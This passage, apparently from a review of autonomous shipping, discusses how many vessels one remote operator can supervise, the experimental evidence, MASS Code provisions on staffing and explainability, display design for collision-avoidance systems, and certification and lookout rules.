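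Problems on different ships can also share a cause. One fog bank can push three neighbouring ships out of their operational envelopes, and a failed satellite link or a faulty software update can affect the whole fleet. If all seven of an operator's ships need five minutes of help at once, the last one waits half an hour. A centre can reduce this risk by giving each operator ships in different sea areas, using more than one communications provider and updating the software on one ship at a time. It can also stagger port arrivals, which it knows about in advance.

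Another remedy is to let a team share the ships. In the same model, the average wait is 1.6 minutes if three operators have three ships each and never help one another, but 13 seconds if any of them can take any of the nine ships. The 13-second figure assumes that a colleague can help an unfamiliar ship as quickly as its usual operator can. A colleague who needs two extra minutes to understand the situation would lose more time than sharing saves.

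### Thirteen people at MARIN

Arholm's 2019 experiment at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, part of a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared people supervising different numbers of ships. The 13 participants were students, current and former mariners, and staff who monitor port traffic. Four watched one ship, four watched three and five watched six. Each completed four half-hour scenarios. The first had no planned problems. The other three included a ship that broke the collision regulations, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart and a rudder failure.

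Participants rated their own situation awareness and workload after each scenario. Arholm also measured their reaction times from eye-tracking recordings and how close their ship came to the other vessel. Lower figures are better in every column of this table.

| Ships watched | Awareness score | Workload score | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
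| 6 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Awareness and workload differed statistically significantly only between the groups with one ship and six. Reaction times and passing distances did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Arholm concludes that the system failed to support awareness of more than one ship, but the tests do not establish this, because the group with three ships did not differ significantly from either of the others. Each group had only four or five people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

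The self-ratings are also weak evidence of safety, because participants who felt more aware did not keep measurably further from other vessels. In the incident that developed fastest, most participants ran aground or had a collision. The interface probably contributed to this, because it had no audible alarms and finding out how close another vessel would pass took eight clicks.

The errors participants made when supervising several ships are more informative than the averages. When a participant selected a different ship, the radar switched to it but the control window did not. Some participants then took control of the wrong ship, and at least one ship ran aground as a result. Arholm calls this "ship confusion", by analogy with mode confusion. Man and Persson describe a related mistake, the "carryover effect", in which an operator attributes information about one vessel to another.

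Twice, a participant supervising six ships slowed one down manually, turned to the others and came back to find it aground. Both groundings happened in the scenario without a planned incident. Every participant with more than one ship focused too much on a single ship at some point. One participant suggested a prompt for any ship the operator had not checked for a certain time.

Participants watching only one ship also had a problem, and they tapped their fingers, whistled and took phone calls. When Arholm asked how many ships one person could safely supervise, the answers ranged from two to more than ten. The most common answer was four, but only three people gave it.

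The traffic was lighter than most participants thought realistic, and each scenario had at most one planned incident. The study therefore did not systematically test what happens when two ships need help at the same time. In a later experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people performed worse with three ferries than with one, which is better evidence that the number of vessels affects performance. Neither study establishes a safe limit.

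### Has anyone shown that it works?

In December 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge* reported that its researchers knew of no published demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. The studies and company trials reported since then do not appear to provide one.

*Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes a Japanese experiment with more realistic traffic. An experienced captain watched replays of recorded voyages, monitoring four vessels at once, while sensors tracked eye movements and heart activity. The captain's mental workload stayed stable across six scenarios, and where the captain looked depended on how congested the sea was. Murai concludes that operators need experience of both the ship and the sea area.

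The captain monitored real voyages but could not intervene in them, whereas the trouble at MARIN came from interventions. The presentation does not report the number of participants. A stable workload is encouraging, but it could also mean that the captain had missed something. To settle the question, researchers would need to test operators who can take control, over full-length watches, with occasional problems on two ships at once.

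### How working centres are staffed in 2026

Most of what is known about working centres comes from the companies that run or equip them. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes centres as still largely organised around one operator per vessel.

Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, has increased the number of vessels per operator in steps. In July 2025 it received approval to operate one vessel from shore, and that October it expanded to two vessels per operator, according to Workboat365. The trial with three vessels followed in February 2026. The programme for *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), a June session of the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference, listed no later step.

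The project moves the chief engineer's job ashore, and Kongsberg Maritime describes the work as monitoring and controlling power, ballast water and deck machinery. Bridge teams on board still navigated during the trial, so these figures do not show that one navigator can supervise three ships. The technician on the first three-vessel shift told Workboat365 that good tools helped but that talking with the crew made the arrangement work. An operator supervising ships without crews would have a harder job and no crew to talk to.

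Massterly has outlined a bridge team of three operators and a supervisor. The software would act as lookout and helmsman, each operator as officer of the watch and the supervisor as master. If such a team had nine ships, each operator would watch three, but the average would be 2.25 ships per person with the supervisor included. Staffing claims are therefore hard to compare unless it is clear whether they count supervisors.

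The planned displays resemble what the participants at MARIN asked for. Krogness reports that operators would normally see only the most critical information about each ship. When one ship had a problem, the screens would switch to a full view of that ship. Changing every screen together should make operators less likely to confuse one ship with another, but they still have to notice the alert. At MARIN, participants took an average of 55 seconds to react in the scenario that relied on a silent red warning in the corner of a screen.

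Krogness says that if several ships had problems at once, another crew ashore would take over some of them. This is a sensible plan for unrelated faults, but a fog bank or a failed link could keep the second crew just as busy, so the centre would need reserve staff who are not already supervising ships.

Companies that run small uncrewed vessels give even less detail. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company Ocean Infinity says that a small team ashore can oversee multiple vessels in its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East if the data and procedures support it. OMS Group, which surveys routes for subsea cables, has opened a centre in Singapore that employs certified master mariners as pilots and keeps a continuous watch, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*. Neither company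 states how many vessels each person supervises.

### Several ships under the MASS Code

The MASS Code's provisions on centres with several ships do not set a maximum number of ships per operator. Under paragraph 5.9.4, such a centre should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, setting out the people needed to run it. The centre should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve.

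The plan is necessary because three documents could each be satisfactory but depend on the same operator, and a flag state that looked only at its own ship would not notice. Paragraph 5.9.6 adds that manning should account for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so a plan based on average workload would not be enough.

In paragraph 6.4.2, the IMO gives the example of a centre approved to control one ship, and says it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval if the centre adds a second. The wording is weak for a change that affects every ship the centre already controls. In the queueing model, adding a fourth ship to an operator's three raises the average wait for all of them from 1.6 to 2.7 minutes. A review should therefore cover the existing ships too, even if they sail under other flags.

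Under paragraph 13.4.2, workstations that show alerts from several ships should be able to sort them by ship and pass a selected ship's alerts to another workstation. Sorting makes it harder to confuse two ships, but an operator also needs to see the most urgent alert across the fleet. A designer could group the alerts by ship and put the ship with the most urgent one at the top.

Under paragraph 13.4.3, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of a ship in an emergency and keep control until the emergency is over. An operator dedicated to one ship cannot watch six others, so a centre with several ships needs someone else to take over the other ships immediately.

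Paragraph 13.4.4 classifies abnormal situations that concern more than one ship as alarms, which call for immediate attention. This suits a failed link or a fog bank. Taken literally, it also makes a minor sensor fault an alarm if it appears on two ships. That may be right if both faults come from the same software update, but an alarm for two unrelated faults would only distract the operator. Before approving a master plan, a flag state could ask the centre to simulate a link failure on all its ships at once and time how long the last ship waits for help.

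## Explaining the system's decisions to the operator

An operator supervising several ships will often look closely at one only when its software is about to change the ship's course. To judge the plan, the operator needs to know which vessels the system has detected, how it classifies the encounter, what it will do and when, and how uncertain its assessment is.

Human-factors researchers distinguish between transparency, which means showing what the system perceives and does, and explainability, which means showing its aims and reasoning. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to ships. For example, marking each detected vessel makes a system more transparent, and giving the reason for turning to starboard instead of port makes it more explainable.

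### From a route line to a full explanation

Suppose two minutes into the crossing encounter, the navigation system announces that it will turn the container ship 40 degrees to starboard at the five-minute mark. The operator has three minutes to object. A designer could build up the display in six steps, each of which exposes a different kind of mistake.

| The display adds | What the operator sees | A mistake the operator could now catch |
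|---|---|---|
| Route line | A dotted line that bends to starboard and later rejoins the route | The line crosses shallow water |
| Detected vessels | A mark on the ferry, but none on the fishing boat beyond it | The system has missed the fishing boat |
| Type of encounter | "Ferry crossing from starboard, own ship gives way" | The system expects the ferry to give way |
| Action and timing | "Turn 40° to starboard in 3 minutes, pass 1 mile behind ferry" | The turn comes too late |
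| Rejected alternatives | "Keep course: collision. Turn to port: passes ahead of ferry" | The system rejected a safer manoeuvre to save a few minutes |
| Certainty and assumptions | "Radar, AIS and camera agree. Assumes ferry keeps course and speed" | The ferry has already begun to turn |

The second step helps only if the operator can compare the marks with another source, such as the plain radar picture. Even then, the operator can easily overlook a missing mark.

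The last step is the hardest to design. A figure such as "95 per cent sure" could refer to the ferry's position, its identity or what it will do next. The system also cannot give a confidence figure for a vessel it has not detected. Stating the assumptions is probably more useful than a figure, because the operator can check whether the ferry is keeping its course.

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar layers: what the system perceives, how it reasons, what it decides and what it plans to do. It bases them on an analysis of what navigators need to know. The analysis for van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, included observations and interviews with 11 navigators, and five navigators took part in workshops to design the displays.

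### How much of the reasoning to show

The main experiment on these layers is van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. Thirty-four navigators interpreted output from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

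Navigators had better situation awareness when the display revealed more, and their mental workload did not increase. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed navigators down, whichever display they used. Comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, was an exception, because navigators with a more transparent display still understood the system's reasoning in complex traffic.

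This is good evidence that navigators can use such information, and it comes from a much larger group than most experiments in this field. However, their task was to interpret the system's plans, so the results do not show whether they would have stopped more of the bad ones. In Storfjorden, officers who felt they understood the system were not clearly better at stopping bad plans. Van de Merwe and colleagues also advise developers to take care when applying transparency where time is critical, as it often is when a supervisor needs transparency most.

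In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) developed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT, a technique in which researchers pause the simulation and question the participants. Participants preferred layers that helped them foresee what would happen next. But the layers did not improve all three levels of awareness equally, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

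These two findings may be connected. If a simulation shows where both ships will be in ten minutes, the operator no longer has to work it out. That saves effort but also removes a calculation that might have exposed an error in the plan. A designer could ask operators to mark where they expect the ferry to pass before showing them the system's prediction. This would keep them involved, but it would take time and soon irritate them if they had to do it for every encounter.

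*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments from several safety-critical fields. The results generally favoured transparency but varied, so it makes more sense to test each layer of transparency than to assume that every addition helps.

### Nineteen navigators and Wärtsilä's adviser

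Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) is a decision support system from the Finnish equipment maker Wärtsilä. It suggests a change of course or speed, shows the resulting route and indicates which vessel the manoeuvre is mainly meant to avoid. The navigator can look at alternatives and use a "play ahead" function to see how the manoeuvre would unfold. If the navigator accepts a change of course and the autopilot is in track mode, the ship turns automatically at the planned point.

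In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) tested AIM on the full-mission bridge simulators at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The 19 participants were Swedish men. Seven were final-year students, and the others included ship's officers, pilots and instructors. They took part three at a time, each steering a different ship in the same traffic from a separate bridge. There were three scenarios of about 25 minutes each. Every participant completed some with AIM and some without, and nobody repeated a scenario. This produced 33 individual trials with AIM and 30 without.

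Before each run, the participants wrote down what they planned to do and what they expected the other ships to do. The researchers compared these answers with AIM's initial suggestions and with the tracks the ships followed.

| Comparison | Cases that agreed |
|---|---|
| Navigator and AIM chose the same vessel as the main one to avoid | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Navigator's plan resembled AIM's first suggestion | 40 of 55 (73%) |
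| Navigator broadly followed the original plan | 51 of 58 (88%) |
| Navigator predicted another ship's manoeuvre at least roughly | 67 of 109 (61%) |
| Navigator's prediction for another ship matched AIM's first suggestion on that ship | 56 of 110 (51%) |

The 73 per cent figure overstates how closely the plans agreed. In 23 of the 40 cases, the navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM but intended to make it later, often with a larger turn. AIM was set to respond to ships up to 24 minutes before their closest approach, so a different setting would have changed the result.

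In 29 cases, the researchers examined whether AIM had influenced the manoeuvre. They judged that it probably had in 11, when participants departed from their own plan and did what AIM suggested. They saw no influence in 16 and could not tell in two. Only seven participants in all the runs, with or without AIM, abandoned their plan completely, so in at least some of the 11 cases the participant only adjusted the plan. The traffic may also have led a navigator to the same solution as AIM without being influenced by it. There were too few runs to show whether AIM made navigation safer.

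The study produced no scores for situation awareness or workload. In the interviews, participants said that playing a manoeuvre ahead helped them see how the traffic might develop and when to return to their route. Their predictions of other ships' movements were often wrong, so they probably needed this help. But the function assumes that other ships keep their course and speed, so the animation will be wrong if one of them is the give-way ship and gives way as required.

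Some of the difficulties arose because AIM did not explain its suggestions:

- Participants on a stand-on ship were confused when AIM suggested a manoeuvre. The suggestion was to keep course and speed for at least 15 minutes, then turn as a last resort if the other ships had not acted.
- AIM offered a full circle as an emergency option but did not label it as one. Some participants thought it was as valid as the other suggestions.
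- In one scenario, AIM suggested turning to port although another ship was approaching head-on, 12 miles away. Only one participant had considered this.

A short label would have resolved the first two. In the third, AIM was mainly avoiding a slower ship that it was about to overtake. Weber and colleagues thought the turn might be good seamanship, because there was land to starboard and the oncoming ship was far away. But if the oncoming ship turned to starboard, as the regulations require, the two could come into a new conflict. Without knowing the reason for the turn, a navigator could not tell whether AIM had found a clever solution or overlooked the oncoming ship.

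Participants wanted to know how and why AIM produced its suggestions. The researchers could not have explained this in any detail, because Wärtsilä kept the algorithms secret for commercial reasons.

### Explaining a plan by comparison

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose and colleagues therefore explain a manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. Their planner gives each possible manoeuvre a cost for collision risk, for breaking the regulations, for departing from the planned course and speed, and so on. It adds up these costs and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the software finds the objective on which the plan most improves on the alternative:

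reported reason = the objective with the largest value of (cost of alternative – cost of plan)

In the crossing encounter, holding course would lead to a collision, while turning to starboard takes the container ship about one mile behind the ferry. The explanation for turning to starboard rather than holding course would therefore be the passing distance. A 40-degree turn to port would also clear the ferry by about a mile, but the container ship would pass ahead of it. Since the distances are about the same, the explanation for turning to starboard rather than port would be the rule against passing ahead.

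Four experienced deck officers tried the system with videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. They saw the proposed track, the original route and one alternative, with a short reason for rejecting each of the last two. All four accepted the proposals in both encounters with a single vessel. When two vessels approached head-on, three officers declined, wanting instead to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the regulations. In the fourth encounter, the officers' ship had to give way to one vessel while another had to give way to it, and only one officer declined.

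The officers generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide, and their ratings suggested a higher workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

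The study had no trials without explanations, so it shows what four officers thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their decisions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the officers' enthusiasm may have been due to novelty. The simulated system was also given the exact position of every other vessel, so the study did not cover the case of the undetected fishing boat.

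### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person over-relies on a system when they follow it though it is wrong, and under-relies on it when they reject it though it is right. The same person can do both. In the Storfjorden experiment's measures, over-reliance lowers a supervisor's sensitivity and under-reliance lowers specificity.

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time. The students followed its advice only 71 per cent of the time. On average, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance when they followed the advice as when they did not.

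Suppose a system recommends left or right and is correct 87 per cent of the time. People who cannot tell its good advice from its bad will choose correctly about 66 times in 100 if they follow 71 of every 100 recommendations at random, 77 times if they follow 87, and 87 times if they follow them all. They do best by accepting every recommendation rather than 87 per cent of them, but they then contribute nothing as supervisors. An explanation is valuable if it helps them reject the 13 wrong recommendations.

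The students followed 89 per cent of the advice to turn right, which agreed with the collision rules they had learned, but only 63 per cent of the advice to turn left. Officers in Storfjorden also overrode a sound proposal when a ferry did not behave as the regulations led them to expect. An explanation is probably most useful when the system's plan departs from a familiar rule. But such departures are riskier at sea than in the students' task, because the other ship's officer also expects people to follow the rules.

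In the first of two new experiments, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 psychology students that the aid based its advice on passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. These students followed the advice more often and performed better than those in the earlier experiment. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rules into account, so part of the improvement may have come from advice that was easier to accept. In the second experiment, showing the aid's confidence level brought no benefit. Students' stated trust was only weakly related to how often they followed the advice, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

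Evidence from ships and professional navigators is thinner. The grounding of *Royal Majesty* is a clear case of over-reliance, and the passive decision-making that Madsen and colleagues observed may be another sign of it. The needless interventions in Storfjorden are evidence of under-reliance, except where officers only wanted to start the same manoeuvre sooner.

The AIM interviews suggest how the same person could come to trust a tool too little or too much. If an early suggestion conflicted with their own plan, participants tended to dismiss the tool as useless or even dangerous. If the early suggestions matched their plan, they were more tolerant of later ones that didn't. First impressions are a poor basis for reliance, because the first few encounters reveal little about how the tool will handle an unusual one. Training should therefore include both good and bad suggestions and explain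 why each was good or bad.

### When an explanation does harm

Each of the six steps in the crossing encounter adds something to the screen. With four vessels nearby, the operator might have to read four classifications and several alternatives, as well as the chart underneath. The extra text could hide the fishing boat that the display is meant to help the operator find.

The operator also needs time to read an explanation, and 60 words take 15 seconds at 240 words a minute. In the head-on encounter with the tanker, the operator has that time after a warning at 6 miles but not after one at 2 miles.

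A persuasive explanation of a bad plan is more dangerous than clutter. Suppose the turn to starboard takes the container ship towards the undetected fishing boat. The display correctly shows that the ship will pass one mile behind the ferry and comply with the rule against passing ahead, but the plan is still wrong. An operator shown only a route line might have looked along it and seen the boat, while one who has read two good reasons for the turn may feel there is nothing left to check.

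The comparison method makes this worse in one respect, because it reports only the objectives on which the plan is better than the alternative. The alternatives also come from the planner's own list, on which the chosen plan already has the lowest total cost. Every comparison therefore favours the plan. A fairer display would add the plan's greatest disadvantage, such as bringing the ship closer to the coast. It could also list the vessels included in the calculation, so the operator could check whether any are missing.

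### Layers, requests and early approval

Designers can reduce clutter by keeping a few items always visible and showing the rest on request. Jose and colleagues recommend exploring this, since the officers disagreed about when explanations should appear and did not need them in simple encounters. But an operator who is confident in a mistaken judgement will not ask for an explanation, so the marks on detected vessels, the planned action and its timing, and the main assumptions should stay on the screen. The comparison with other manoeuvres can be shown only on request, except perhaps when the plan departs from the usual rule.

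The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers 100 studies and describes methods that range from risk indicators on the chart and heat maps of how robust a manoeuvre is to displays that trace a decision to a particular collision regulation. Designers can also make the sensor data clearer before it reaches the screen. An operator who understands why a plan is bad still needs a quick way to replace it, and Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, say that alternative decisions should be easy to carry out.

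The 2025 review proposes a display that estimates the operator's workload and adapts what it explains and when. In principle, a busy operator would get a shorter explanation. However, the software might mistake quiet concentration for boredom and add text when the operator needs to concentrate. A display that changes by itself also makes it harder to know where to look. Until someone has tested such a system on full watches, a button that opens the explanation is the safer choice.

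Starting the explanation earlier gives the operator more time to read it without shortening the display. Jose and colleagues simulate the traffic forward in five-second steps until the planner would first leave the route, then explain that manoeuvre in advance. The operator could approve it straight away and return their attention to another ship.

Early approval also carries a risk, because the ferry might alter course after the operator has agreed. The approval should therefore apply only while the stated assumptions hold. If the ferry turns, the system should withdraw the approval, show what has changed and request approval again. Designers have to choose carefully how large a change of course triggers a new request, since requests after every small change would recreate the alarm problem.

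### Asking the system questions

A language model could let an operator ask "Why not slow down?" instead of searching through menus. Jose and colleagues suggest conversational AI as a possible next step, partly because the officers were unsure whether the fixed explanations were enough. Three of the four officers also wanted to choose the alternative themselves. There appears to be no published experiment in which supervisors question a ship's collision-avoidance system through a language model. Researchers have tested language models for a different task, choosing cautious manoeuvres.

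The way such an interface produces its answers matters more than their phrasing. In a careful design, the language model would translate the operator's question into a request to the planner, which would calculate the best manoeuvre at lower speed. The model would then put the planner's figures into words. In the container ship example, it might answer that slowing down would leave the ship half a mile from the ferry instead of one mile. If the model answered from its general knowledge of seamanship, it could give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, and the operator could not tell from the wording which kind of answer it was.

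A conversation also depends on the operator asking the right question. An operator who suspects a gap can ask which radar echoes the system has ignored, but one who has not thought of the fishing boat will probably ask about the ferry. A useful experiment would give some supervisors a fixed display and others a conversational one, and include vessels that the navigation software had missed. It should measure how many bad plans each group stopped and how quickly. Ratings of how helpful the conversation felt would be much less informative, because a fluent wrong answer may also feel helpful.

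### Explainability and controllability in the MASS Code

Under paragraph 10.4 of the MASS Code, software should be transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and "for all decision-making processes". The IMO wants relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers made it and how it operates. Methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit.

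Taken literally, "all decision-making processes" includes the neural networks that recognise vessels in camera images, and even their developers cannot fully explain how these networks reach a result. A workable interpretation is that operators must be able to check the result, for instance by seeing a box around the ferry in the image. Auditors need more information, including what kinds of vessels the training images contained and how often the software missed small boats. A manufacturer that kept its algorithms as secret as Wärtsilä did in the AIM study would struggle to meet this provision, although it could show them to an auditor in confidence.

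Paragraph 10.4 does not explicitly call for an on-screen explanation before each manoeuvre, so a manufacturer could argue that a training course and a good manual are enough. That argument is harder to make under paragraph 10.7, on controllability, which states that software should give operators "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" and let them verify at any time that the system is working correctly. Operators should also be able to take control, adjust or override what the system does, and get understandable feedback on their own actions.

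A route line alone would probably not be enough, because the operator cannot use it to check what the system has detected. A display with only two buttons, one to accept the plan and one to take over the ship, would also make it hard to adjust the plan. The operator should be able, for example, to tell the system to pass further behind a ferry without steering by hand.

The IMO sets no test for any of this, but a flag state could base one on the crossing encounter. Operators would see several versions of the encounter. In one, the system's plan would be sound. In the others, the system would miss the fishing boat, expect the ferry to give way, or turn too late. Half the operators would have the full display and half would have only the route line. Those with the full display should stop more of the bad plans in time without interrupting more of the sound ones. If the display only makes them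 more confident, the manufacturer should have to redesign it.

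## What the rules ask of the human, and who answers for failure

A good display shows an operator what the ship is about to do. The MASS Code also covers what the operator must be able to do in response, and who is responsible for the ship if its planned action was wrong.

### Always able and prepared

Under paragraph 8.7.1, everyone who manages an autonomous ship, on board or ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it "if required". In the crossing encounter, the operator reads that the container ship will turn to pass behind the ferry, checks the radar picture for other vessels, finds the fishing boat, and stops the turn.

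The IMO doesn't define when verification is appropriate, so a shipowner could decide that operators need to verify only the manoeuvres that the software marks as uncertain. The Code is stricter about the voyage plan, which the software should not use or modify until the master has approved it. Manoeuvres to avoid a collision don't need this approval, which makes sense because waiting for it could make them too late. But a long detour around a fishing fleet could count as either a change to the voyage plan or a manoeuvre to avoid a collision, and the owner should settle beforehand which rule applies.

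Paragraph 8.7.2 goes much further. Crews and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody can meet this standard if it is read literally, because even someone already at the controls needs time to take over, and an intervention can itself endanger the ship, as two did in the Storfjorden experiment. A workable reading is that a takeover should leave the ship no worse off than if the software had carried on or entered a fallback state.

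Even on that reading, "always" is hard to reconcile with an empty bridge at night or one operator for seven ships. A flag state could ask the owner to name who is prepared to take over at each stage of the voyage.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction between requiring human oversight and defining autonomy as operation without human intervention. Friedman worked from a draft, but the adopted Code contains both provisions. They can be reconciled, because an autopilot steers without human intervention while an officer oversees it, and the Code calls a process autonomous only "under specified conditions". Friedman's doubt is justified for a ship that nobody oversees, which may be technically possible but could not comply with paragraph 8.7.

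### One master at a time

A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene (paragraph 8.7.3). Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment (paragraph 14.2.1). The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if crew or other people are.

The insistence on a master has an older legal basis in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a flag state to ensure that each of its ships is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. The convention does not specify where they must be.

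Nearly all large autonomous ships carry a crew, so under the Code their masters would sail with them. If an operator ashore steers the ship, the master on board answers for the turns the operator orders. The Code calls for clear lines of authority between the two, and the safe manning document should show which posts are on board and which are ashore. However, the committee decided that it did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The company therefore has to decide when an operator ashore must wake the master.

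The phrase "crew or persons" is also hard to apply. A technician who boards an uncrewed ship to repair a radar is a person on board, so on a strict reading the master would have to be on board too. People rescued from the water are a harder case. Under the Code's chapter on search and rescue, they are expected to be able to communicate with the remote operations centre, which suggests that the drafters accepted a master ashore in that case.

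The rule that each ship has one master does not limit a master to one ship. An IMO working group had supported the idea of a master with several ships in principle but left the conditions for later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) is a German draft that names as co-sponsors the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Nautical Institute, the shipmasters' federation IFSMA and the transport workers' federation ITF. It proposed postponing the question to the experience-building phase, and no provision in the Code settles it. A master with seven ships would be responsible for all of them during an emergency on one, but able to act only for that one.

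### Do remote operators need time at sea?

Paragraph 14.4.2 sets the minimum for remote operators at a level "not less than" that of the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. On top of that, they should:

- demonstrate that they can perform the functions of their post;
- complete training in remote operations, with an evaluation of what they have learned;
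- learn how the centre's systems and the ship's systems work;
- familiarise themselves with each ship assigned to them;
- take part in the drills that the ship requires.

Crew members on board need extra training in the ship's technology as well, and should practise emergencies together with the operators ashore.

An STCW certificate normally requires time at sea. A trainee officer needs at least 12 months within an approved training programme, or 36 months without one. To command a ship of 3,000 gross tonnage or more, an officer needs another three years at sea in that role, or two if at least one was as chief mate.

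It is less clear whether a remote operator needs this too. Paragraph 14.4.2 refers to the STCW level, but paragraph 14.1.2 says only that the flag state "may" consider STCW standards for posts in a remote operations centre. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) describes this wording as a decision "for the present". A flag state could argue that an operator trained entirely in simulators has reached an equivalent level. The German draft left less room for this argument because it would have required remote watchkeepers to hold STCW qualifications "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship", as well as training in remote operations.

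The case for requiring sea time is that an operator who has handled a ship has ship sense and can imagine what the screen leaves out. Murai also considers experience of the ship and the sea area necessary. The federations behind the draft represent seafarers, who would benefit if only seafarers could do the work, but that interest does not make their argument wrong.

Months at sea may also be the wrong measure. Navigators did no better overall than gamers when supervising simulated ferries, and more experienced masters did not report needing less time to take charge after a call to the bridge. Crewless ships would also train no new seafarers, so if every remote operator must first work on a conventional ship, the supply of operators will depend on jobs that the technology is meant to reduce.

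Both studies were small, and neither tested a long watch on a large ship. Sea time is a crude measure, but it is the only preparation with a long record. Regulators therefore have good reason to keep it until someone has compared operators with and without it on the same tests.

Officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by showing that they have spent at least 12 months of that time at sea. Under paragraph 14.5.1, a flag state may accept experience in a remote operations centre instead. Someone could qualify at 25, move ashore and still hold a valid certificate at 50 without having sailed again. This would make centres easier to staff, but hours of uneventful supervision are weak evidence that an operator can still handle a failure, so a flag state could also require a simulator test.

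The committee agreed to develop the training rules in three steps. The Code contains the general provisions, guidance should follow during the experience-building phase, and binding standards come last. Until the guidance exists, each flag state decides what counts as adequate training in remote operations.

### Can cameras keep a lookout?

Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and every other available means that suits the conditions, to make "a full appraisal" of the situation and the risk of collision.

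The rule applies to the vessel and does not require a person to do the looking. One can therefore argue that cameras provide sight, microphones provide hearing, and the quality of the appraisal is what counts. SOLAS offers a partial precedent, because it normally requires a ship with a totally enclosed bridge to carry equipment that relays outside sound signals to the officer.

On the opposite reading, sight and hearing meant human senses when governments agreed the rules in 1972, and an appraisal is an act of judgement. Rule 2 also refers to the ordinary practice of seamen, which has always included a person keeping a lookout. No court appears to have decided which reading applies to a large autonomous ship.

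A remote human watch faces a different obstacle, because STCW requires the officer in charge of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a location, even if it is in another country. In May 2026 one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience with these centres to decide this, and wanted to wait for evidence from the experience-building phase, but the provision stayed in. However, a voluntary code cannot amend a treaty, and another state insisted on its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, so some countries on the route may not accept a remote watch that satisfies the flag state.

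Whether a remote watch is adequate in practice depends on the equipment. In fog, a ship under way sounds a long blast at least every two minutes, and a vessel engaged in fishing adds two short ones. An operator without a microphone feed would miss this signal, which might be the first sign of the fishing boat. An operator whose panorama does not extend astern, or whose picture has frozen unnoticed, could also miss a vessel and so cannot make a full appraisal.

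Someone who supervises three ships cannot keep a continuous lookout for all of them, so the software has to. A flag state could test the software by sailing past small boats, buoys and swimmers by day, at night and in rain, and comparing the distances at which the software and an attentive human lookout detect them. If people typically spot a wooden boat at one mile and the software detects it only at half a mile, a container ship travelling at 12 knots has two and a half minutes less to avoid it.

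The comparison should account for human failings. Both ships in the *Solong* collision had crews, but neither had a dedicated lookout. For now, the safest arrangement is software that monitors continuously and a person who checks what it detects.

### Approve, supervise or stay out of the way

People who agree that someone should be responsible still disagree about what that person should do when the ship needs to turn.

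Some want a person to approve each significant action. Mariners in Porathe's route-exchange trials insisted that the final decision stay with the captain, and Japan requires human involvement in every task on ships that have passed only the first step of its inspection. Requiring approval prevents the software from acting on an error unless someone agrees to the action. It also keeps the person involved, at least until they start approving actions without thinking, as people do when they silence alarms.

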